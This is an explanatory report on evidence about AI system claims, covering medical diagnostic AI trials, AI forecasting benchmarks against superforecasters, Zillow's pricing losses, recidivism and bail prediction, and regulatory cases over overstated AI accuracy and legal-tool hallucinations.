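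Google built its system AMIE to question patients, which is harder than reading their records. In earlier studies with actors playing patients, it did as well as primary care doctors or better. A common criticism was that the doctors had to type, which they don't normally do. Typing does seem to have made doctors worse at taking a history, but not at diagnosis, in the pilot study reported in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026). In that study, which a computer graded, they scored 57.5% for history-taking by text and 72.5% by video. For reasoning and diagnosis, they scored 75% by text and 76.2% by video, while AMIE scored 92.5% and 97.5%.

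*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE with 100 real patients, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety. The diagnosis in the patient's record eight weeks later was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know which list came from whom rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but rated the doctors' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective.

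The doctors received AMIE's conversation and suggested diagnoses before the appointment and could examine the patient, which should have helped them in the comparison. But doctors who may have read AMIE's suggestions also wrote the records that supplied the final diagnosis, which could have favoured AMIE. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or could only use a phone. A hundred patients are also too few to show that AMIE and the doctors were equally good, or to detect rare but dangerous mistakes.

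Moving to a new hospital probably affects language models less than it affected Epic's first model, because they don't depend on one hospital's records and practices. AMIE used a general Google model with no special medical training. But most of these studies come from a few American institutions, and the systems' developers ran several of the studies. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel, where the emergency study and the AMIE study also took place. It will not show how Microsoft's system performs at a very different hospital.

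### People who use the models

Access to a model that outscores doctors doesn't necessarily improve their diagnoses. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 for a set of written cases. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. The researchers had written its prompt carefully, whereas the doctors had no training in using it, so some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors who used it reflects skill in writing prompts.

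The gap is wider when members of the public use the models. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group who could use any source they liked. Many left out important details or didn't follow a correct suggestion from the model.

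Later evidence on doctors is similar. A meta-analysis reported in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) found that language models improved doctors' diagnoses only slightly. In a trial of certified diagnostic software, doctors saved time but were no more accurate, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

### A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics

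The largest test of whether a language model helps real patients took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers there have three years' training and see patients on their own. A tool called AI Consult checks the notes they type into a computer and warns them of possible mistakes. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*, OpenAI and Penda reported in July 2025 that the tool had reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% in a study of nearly 40,000 visits.

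*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 of the clinics between April and July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

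The two studies' results are compatible. OpenAI and Penda's study graded what clinicians had written in the records, and the trial also found better notes with the tool, including more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Patients didn't clearly recover more often, partly because about 98% of them had no treatment failure with or without the tool. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that estimate is right, the tool would prevent about a quarter of failures at a cost of $0.04 per patient, but the trial was too small to tell whether it is.

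Clinicians also often did not fully follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel considered 72% of their decisions unjustified.

Individual patients can still benefit. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a baby whose heart defect she would otherwise have missed. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models would probably give better advice. But most of its warnings were already sound, and Agweyu and colleagues' results suggest that getting clinicians to act on them would help patients more than a more accurate model would.

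## Systems that predict events, prices and people's conduct

Most tests of medical AI use cases whose answers are already known, but researchers can ask a forecasting system about elections or wars that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in its training data. On such questions, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. Systems that price houses or predict what one person will do have had less success, though some may still do better than the people who would otherwise decide.

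### How ForecastBench works

Testing a forecaster on past events is quicker than waiting for new ones, but it is hard to rule out that information about the outcomes has leaked to it. The Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* presented a bot that got 87.7% of 177 past questions right, while the Metaculus crowd got 87.0%. Its developers tried to restrict it to information available at the time. A sceptic in the discussion thread *AI forecasting bots incoming* offered bets that it would do worse on future events.

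The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem with ForecastBench, whose questions are all about the future. Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced it in *ForecastBench* (2025). Every two weeks the institute releases a new set of questions, currently 500. Software generates half of them from data series. One such question is whether the Philippines will have more riots over the next few months than its recent average. The other half come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

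For comparison, 39 superforecasters and a group from the general public answered 200 of the questions in July 2024. The leaderboard uses each group's median forecast. AI systems that joined later answered different questions, so the institute adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters averaged 0.083 on the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, and the market averaged 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is about −0.017.

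Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best models roughly matched the public at forecasting in 2024, and that several had passed it by October 2025. The best AI score was then 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). They extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

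AI systems likely matched the accuracy of superforecasters a few months earlier than forecast. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. This result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

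### When people expected AI to catch up

LEAP's panellists expected slower progress than the trend line implied. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. At about the same time, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds again projected parity for November 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

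Cassi's system passed the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June 2026, but no system was clearly ahead of them on the overall score in July. Since AI has already closed nearly all of the gap, the experts' forecast of 2030 looks much too late.

The superforecasters were the most optimistic group, which is unusual given how badly they underestimated AI in mathematics. Many of them wrote that an early win for AI would mean little because of how the institute designed the test.

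### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, has developed these doubts into a detailed critique. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check its objections.

ForecastBench's human baseline comes from superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, and mostly worked alone, while AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* estimates that about eight people answered each question, whereas Good Judgment's own clients get at least 16 forecasters, who can also update their forecasts. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* calls for a contest in which people and AI answer the same questions at the same time.

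Metaculus runs a contest between bots and its own professional forecasters, called Pros. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using only the questions that the Pros did not answer, then compared the bots' combined forecasts with the Pros' on the questions both teams answered. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each season. A negative score means the Pros won.

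| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

On a typical yes/no question, a score of −20 means the Pros gave about 22% more probability than the bots to what happened. By summer 2026 that difference was well under 1%. This largely answers the objection about the frozen baseline, although Hatch points out that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, who normally work in teams. Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

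Good Judgment also objects that many questions are about share prices, temperatures and other subjects where plentiful data gives AI an advantage. The institute replies that AI now also leads on questions from prediction markets, which often need judgement about unusual events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* answers that some of these can also be answered from data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that AI systems may be copying the market price. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price with each of these questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

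Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, calculated in *The Copier Line* how well copying the market price works on ForecastBench, which now reports scores on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored about 71 on market questions, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market.

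Copying therefore can't explain Cassi's result, but the price still accounts for much of the accuracy. When the institute tested ordinary models without access to news, they scored about 68 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always saying 50%. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the price and reviews the forecast if they differ greatly. The superforecasters also saw prices. On these questions, the comparison shows how much Cassi's system and the superforecasters each add to the judgement of a human crowd, which is less impressive than forecasting from scratch.

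Some superforecasters also objected that, with so many AI entries, one will eventually beat the baseline by luck. Dominus's results give this some support. About 90 entries could plausibly be exactly as good as the market, and chance alone would make about two of those look significantly better. Two entries did look significantly better, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Dominus argues that testing these two is fair because other people had already singled them out. This is a good defence for the superforecasters, who were the comparison group from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it topped the same leaderboard. Metaculus avoids this problem by choosing bots on one set of questions and testing them on another, and there the bots only drew level.

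### Questions that AI forecasters still handle badly

Forecasts can be accurate on average and still contradict one another. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) note in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that systems often give related events impossible probabilities, such as a higher chance that a candidate wins by at least 5% than by at least 1%. They trained a small model to reconcile such forecasts using the reasoning behind each, which reduced the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by 9.3%.

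Decision-makers also tend to ask what would happen if they took a particular action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still thought them worse than superforecasters. He also notes that forecasting AI itself remains a weak spot. In early summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September.

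Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, have predicted that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be and people are already near that limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes this prediction and calls it a good test of whether progress stops at the human level. The prediction has held so far, since AI systems have only caught up with human forecasters. A clear AI lead over teams of human forecasters in 2027 would be strong evidence against it.

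### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, publishes estimates of the value of most homes in the country. In 2021 its stated median error was 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for others. The first figure overstates the accuracy of Zillow's own valuations, because Zillow can use the seller's asking price when estimating the value of a listed home. Its home-buying business, started in 2018, mostly bought homes that were not listed. At a median error of 6.9%, half the estimates for $300,000 homes are wrong by more than $20,700.

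Early in 2021 Zillow began using its published home-value estimates as its opening cash offers for some homes. That November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter, and the business lost $881 million over the year.

Errors that average zero across all homes don't average zero across the homes a company buys, because owners know things about their houses that the software doesn't take into account. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $300,000, and the software's estimates are 7% too high for half of them and 7% too low for the other half. If 40 of the 50 owners with high offers accept, but only 10 of the 50 with low offers do, the company pays an average of $312,600, which is 4.2% too much even though the estimates are unbiased overall. Real buyers reduce the loss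 by inspecting homes and charging fees, but these can't fully make up for what owners know.

Zillow also had to predict prices several months ahead, since it needed time to renovate and resell each home. House prices rose quickly in early 2021 and then more slowly, so homes that Zillow bought expecting rapid growth sold for less than planned. The investment bank KeyBanc analyzed 650 Zillow homes and found that the company had listed about two-thirds of them for less than it paid.

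The software was only part of the problem. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers who wanted to buy more homes had raised offers above the pricing models' estimates. Zillow's competitor Opendoor also had to deal with owners accepting offers selectively, and it stayed in business, though it lost more than $1 billion in 2022 when the housing market declined. A company can make lower offers to allow for selective sellers, but a change in the whole market is much harder to allow for because it makes thousands of estimates wrong in the same direction at once.

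### COMPAS and untrained volunteers

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts in several American states have used it when deciding on bail or sentences. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared it with people recruited online who had no stated expertise in criminal justice. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Florida, with details such as age, sex and criminal record, and predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years.

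| Forecaster | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Average volunteer | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Majority vote of 20 volunteers | 67% |
| Formula using only age and number of past convictions | 67% |

About 45% of the defendants were rearrested, so a prediction that none of them would be rearrested would have been right 55% of the time. COMPAS was only ten percentage points more accurate than that, and a formula with two inputs was just as accurate as COMPAS.

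The volunteers, however, learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do, and they read descriptions that left out distracting details. Lin and colleagues reproduced the original result in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and then changed these conditions. Without feedback, or with longer descriptions, people generally did worse than algorithms. For violent crime, which only about one in ten defendants went on to commit, COMPAS was right nearly 90% of the time. People without feedback were right about 60% of the time, mainly because they predicted far too much violence. But predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would also have been right about 90% of the time.

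### How well anyone can predict a life

The weak results for COMPAS might reflect a poor product. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested whether better methods and more data would improve predictions. The organisers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 pieces of information about some 4,200 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers withheld the outcomes for some families and used them to score the predictions.

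For grades and material hardship, the best models had a squared error only about 20% lower than guessing the average for everyone. For the other four outcomes, their error was about 5% lower. A simple model using four inputs chosen by an expert did almost as well.

A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, so better scores may be possible. In a follow-up, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed some of the families and concluded that sample size accounts for only part of the difficulty. Another part comes from influences that the survey never recorded, including events after the last interview, and surveying more families in the same way would not capture those.

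In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) argue more broadly against using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and basing decisions on the predictions. They argue that accuracy is low, that developers often predict something other than what matters (arrests rather than crimes, for example), and that the people in a system's training data differ from the people it is used on. Even an accurate prediction may lead to a bad decision, such as jailing a defendant who is likely to miss a court date when a reminder might be the better response. In a New York experiment that made no predictions about individuals, text messages cut missed court dates by about a fifth.

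The main counterargument is that someone has to decide who is released on bail, and judges also make predictions when they decide. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist, has argued that a biased algorithm is easier to detect and repair than a biased person. Formulas also compared well with experts in much older research. Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in only a small minority.

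Wang and colleagues' objections are strongest where nobody needs to make a prediction, as with the reminders. If a prediction is necessary, a low accuracy figure is inconclusive without a comparable figure for the people who make the decisions now.

### The bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions, using about 750,000 bail decisions in New York City. Judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Using the algorithm's risk ranking to decide whom to jail could have reduced missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 42% without more missed dates. Judges released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%.

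The data don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. If judges notice signs of danger that aren't in the records, such as a defendant's behaviour in court, the algorithm could wrongly treat the people they jailed as safe. To address this, the study compares judges who differ in leniency but receive cases more or less at random. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes are known, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until the total jailed matched a stricter judge's. The algorithm's choices prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judge's did.

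This result is compatible with the COMPAS result, because a formula that is right two-thirds of the time can still beat judges if they apply their own rules inconsistently. Dressel and Farid did not test judges, so their study can't show that courts would do better without software.

The gains in New York were simulated, and courts have found them hard to achieve in practice. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson found that this increased releases only slightly, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime did not fall. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode it, about 90% of the judges made worse decisions than the algorithm, but the rest made better ones. Software might therefore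 help most judges but hamper the few who make better decisions than it does.

### Why event forecasting has gone better

These cases differ in how soon developers learn that a prediction was wrong, and in whether acting on the prediction changes what they can learn.

| System | Usual wait for the result | Effect of acting on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI event forecaster | Weeks or months | Usually none |
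| Zillow's home buying | Several months | Owners choose which offers to accept |
| Bail and crime predictions | Months to two years | Nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done |

A company that builds a forecasting bot can check hundreds of results each season and correct its mistakes before the next one. But Zillow had bought thousands more homes by the time it learned that its summer offers were too high.

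Quick feedback on forecasts is less useful if conditions later change. ForecastBench's scores are weak evidence about forecasts for five or ten years ahead, because most of its long-range questions have not yet resolved. Changing conditions are less of a problem for a bail formula, because age and past convictions have predicted reoffending for decades.

Even predictions based on good data can mislead when people act on them. In one medical example, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true because hospitals treated them as emergencies. A hospital that used the model to send them home would have removed the treatment that kept them alive. Event forecasters can also have this problem. Astral Codex Ten describes a developer who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, but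 that he could not repeat it because the bets had used up the mispriced markets.

Organisations can recover some of the missing information by occasionally ignoring the model. A lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants its software would reject and see how many repay. It will lose money on some of those loans, but otherwise it can't know how many good customers it is turning away. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random, so the bail study had to rely on differences between judges.

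## Advertising and investor claims tested by regulators and independent researchers

Many hospitals bought Epic's sepsis model before outsiders had tested it. When a company's claim about its AI looks doubtful, regulators can demand the company's internal records, which researchers usually can't do. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices misleading advertising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices misleading statements to investors. Both have brought cases against companies that allegedly overstated what their AI could do.

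### Workado's 98% claim

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale, sold a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor tested the model behind the program. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. But Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and that the program could also recognise text from other AI models.

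The students had published test results for several kinds of text, and Workado advertised the result for academic writing. On a mix of human and AI text that wasn't academic, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%. It recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written non-academic texts. Most of Workado's customers wanted to check marketing copy and similar writing, so the lower figures applied to them.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave the program's accuracy on general text as 53%. That figure is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, and it leaves out the results on human writing. If the 74.5% comes from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human ones, while a coin toss would have wrongly flagged half of them. An FTC director's statement that the program "did no better than a coin toss" is therefore too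 harsh, although the model's accuracy was still far below 98%.

### What "competent and reliable evidence" requires

The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence", but it sets no minimum accuracy. The *Decision and Order* defines such evidence as tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness, and Workado must have it each time it repeats the claim. A test on text from 2023 models would therefore probably not support a 2026 advertisement.

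The order also lists the records Workado must keep about its tests. Most of these records would help an outsider find a particular kind of error.

| Record | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Reasons for the choice of methods and measures | The company picked the most flattering measure |
| Sources of the test data and the share of each type of text | The mix makes the task unusually easy |
| Steps taken to keep training data out of the test | Contamination |
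| Reasons why the test data suit the expected uses | The company tested abstracts but sells to marketers |
| Counts of each kind of correct and incorrect answer | A good average hides many missed AI texts |

A detector's measured accuracy depends heavily on the mix of AI and human texts in the test. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 53% of AI texts and 96% of human texts. Its accuracy is about 92% if 10% of the test texts come from AI, but about 57% if 90% do. A company could truthfully advertise either figure, so an accuracy claim needs to include the mix.

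The order has two weaknesses. It does not require independent testing of Workado's products, which two advocacy groups had requested, because the FTC said the existing terms were adequate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) also described a duty to publish a statement of the evidence behind each claim. The final order mentions such a statement but does not require one, so customers may never see the evidence.

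The order applies only to Workado. The company paid no fine, but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), written by the law firm Crowell & Moring as advice to clients, says the standard for AI claims is still developing but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

### DoNotPay and Evolv

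DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", which implied that it performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the company had never tested this. DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle, without admitting the allegation. The case doesn't show how the service actually compared with a lawyer.

Evolv sells AI weapons scanners to schools and stadiums. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that it had exaggerated how well they detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. In 2022 a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student there. According to the FTC, the school then made its scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

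### Claims made to investors

Lawyers call exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI "AI washing". *The First Real Test*, a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes several American cases from before mid-2026. The table adds the later SEC case GenesisAI and the British company Builder.ai, which collapsed in 2025.

| Company | Claim | Finding or allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | AI predicted which companies would succeed | It did not use AI as claimed | Settled in 2024 without admission; $225,000 penalty |
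| Global Predictions | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false or misleading | Settled in 2024 without admission; $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient | Software detected fake views of advertisements | Its chief executive made up the results | Chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case |
| Nate | AI completed online purchases without people | People entered the orders | Alleged; founder pleaded not guilty |
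| Builder.ai | AI did much of the work of building apps | People did most of it | Reported by journalists |
| GenesisAI | Revenue would reach up to $250 million by 2024 | The projection had no reasonable basis | Settled in August 2026 without admission, subject to court approval |

Prosecutors say Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million while claiming that the shopping app completed 93% to 97% of purchases successfully. They allege that effectively none were completed automatically and that contractors in the Philippines and later Romania placed the orders by hand. He allegedly restricted access to internal data on automation and prioritised investors' orders so that they would go smoothly. If this is true, investors could have discovered the human labour only from the company's records or staff, not by testing the app.

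Quinn Emanuel considers Nate the first case of this kind to head for trial instead of a settlement. The guilty plea in the Kubient case is firmer evidence than a settlement, but prosecutors described the crime as accounting fraud, so it is less useful for judging how well the software worked.

The evidence that Builder.ai exaggerated its use of AI is mixed. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, had done so and relied mostly on human engineers. After the company became insolvent, a story spread online that 700 engineers in India had been pretending to be its AI assistant. Former employees disputed this, saying that the assistant was real software and that the company openly hired human programmers to build its customers' apps. Separately, Bloomberg reported that the company had cut its 2024 revenue figure from $220 million to about $55 million.

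GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors to build a marketplace for AI products. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the marketplace remained in testing until 2022 and was never commercially viable, and the advertised waiting list of customers did not exist. The SEC alleged that the company made a projection without grounds for it. This differs from scoring a forecast by its result, because whether a projection is misleading depends on the grounds for it when it was made, not on whether it comes true.

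### Enforcement in late 2026

David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, said on 30 October 2026 that the agency was examining what larger AI companies tell investors (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Investors were worried about a possible AI bubble and about circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another. Woodcock named no company, and the examination does not mean that the SEC has accused any company of wrongdoing.

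Companies have little specific guidance on what to disclose about AI. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), SEC staff said in June 2024 that they would check whether companies had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025, an advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by "AI". Neither the statement nor the recommendation is a binding rule, so the SEC has to rely on general laws against misleading investors.

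The total number of SEC cases also fell, from 583 in the 2024 fiscal year to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Meanwhile, Quinn Emanuel reports that investors filed more class actions over AI claims, with seven in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The 40% fall in SEC cases since 2024 therefore probably reflects the agency's priorities more than any improvement in companies' honesty.

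### Legal research tools

Lawyers have got into trouble for submitting court documents that cite cases a chatbot invented. Companies that sell legal databases responded with AI tools that search the database and then write an answer from the documents they find. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". A hallucination is a false statement that an AI presents as fact.

In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested these tools with 202 legal questions. They set the questions and the grading plan in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it.

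| Tool | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 33% |
| GPT-4 without a legal database | 43% |

The legal tools did better than GPT-4 but were far from hallucination-free. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Ask Practical Law AI's 17% hallucination rate overstates its reliability, because more than 60% of its answers were incomplete and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

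LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that its linked citations would lead to real documents, not that every answer would be right. The study partly supports this defence, since the tools seldom invented cases. More often they misdescribed a real case or cited one that had since been overruled. But a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" could easily expect more than a working link, and a misdescribed case may be harder to spot than an invented one.

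Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which isn't meant for general research into court decisions. The company had refused the researchers' request for access to the Westlaw tool. It then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool did worse. Thomson Reuters also said its own tests found about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask.

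The Stanford questions were not a random sample of lawyers' work. Twenty-two of them contained a false premise, such as that a judge had dissented in a case when she had not. But these questions can't explain the whole result, because even if Westlaw's tool had failed all 22, it would still have hallucinated on about 25% of the others. The company's 90% figure might be accurate for its customers' questions, but outsiders can't check it without the questions and the grades.

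Newer tests of other products are more favourable. In 2025 Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 127 law students did legal tasks with or without AI. Work done with Vincent AI, a tool that searches a legal database, contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared the performance of three specialist tools, ChatGPT and lawyers on legal research questions. The AI systems scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%.

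Neither test included the LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters tools, so the tests don't measure how much those tools have improved since 2024. But the Vals result suggests that a tool can make frequent mistakes, which makes "hallucination-free" a false description, and still do better than the lawyers who would otherwise do the research.

### How regulators and researchers choose what to test

These cases give good evidence about particular claims. For example, Workado's 98% claim was unsupported for the uses it advertised, whether or not the company admits it. But the cases can't show how common unsupported claims are, because regulators don't choose companies at random. The FTC issues a complaint only when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law.

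These cases don't show how common false accuracy claims are, because they were not chosen at random. If a regulator investigated the 20 most suspicious of 1,000 advertised accuracy figures and found 18 false, the share of false figures among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1.8% to 99.8%. Regulators are also more likely to find claims that are easy to disprove. The students' results were publicly available online, whereas a company that advertises 95% accuracy for a system that achieves 90% may never attract attention. The Stanford researchers did not start from a complaint, but they tested only three tools, and they chose well-known ones with unusually bold advertising.

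Estimating the rate would require testing the claims of a random sample of AI products on their customers' real cases. The FTC could do part of this work, because it can order companies to hand over information for a study without suspecting them of anything. It has used that power to examine partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and could use it to ask a random sample of vendors for the evidence behind their accuracy figures.
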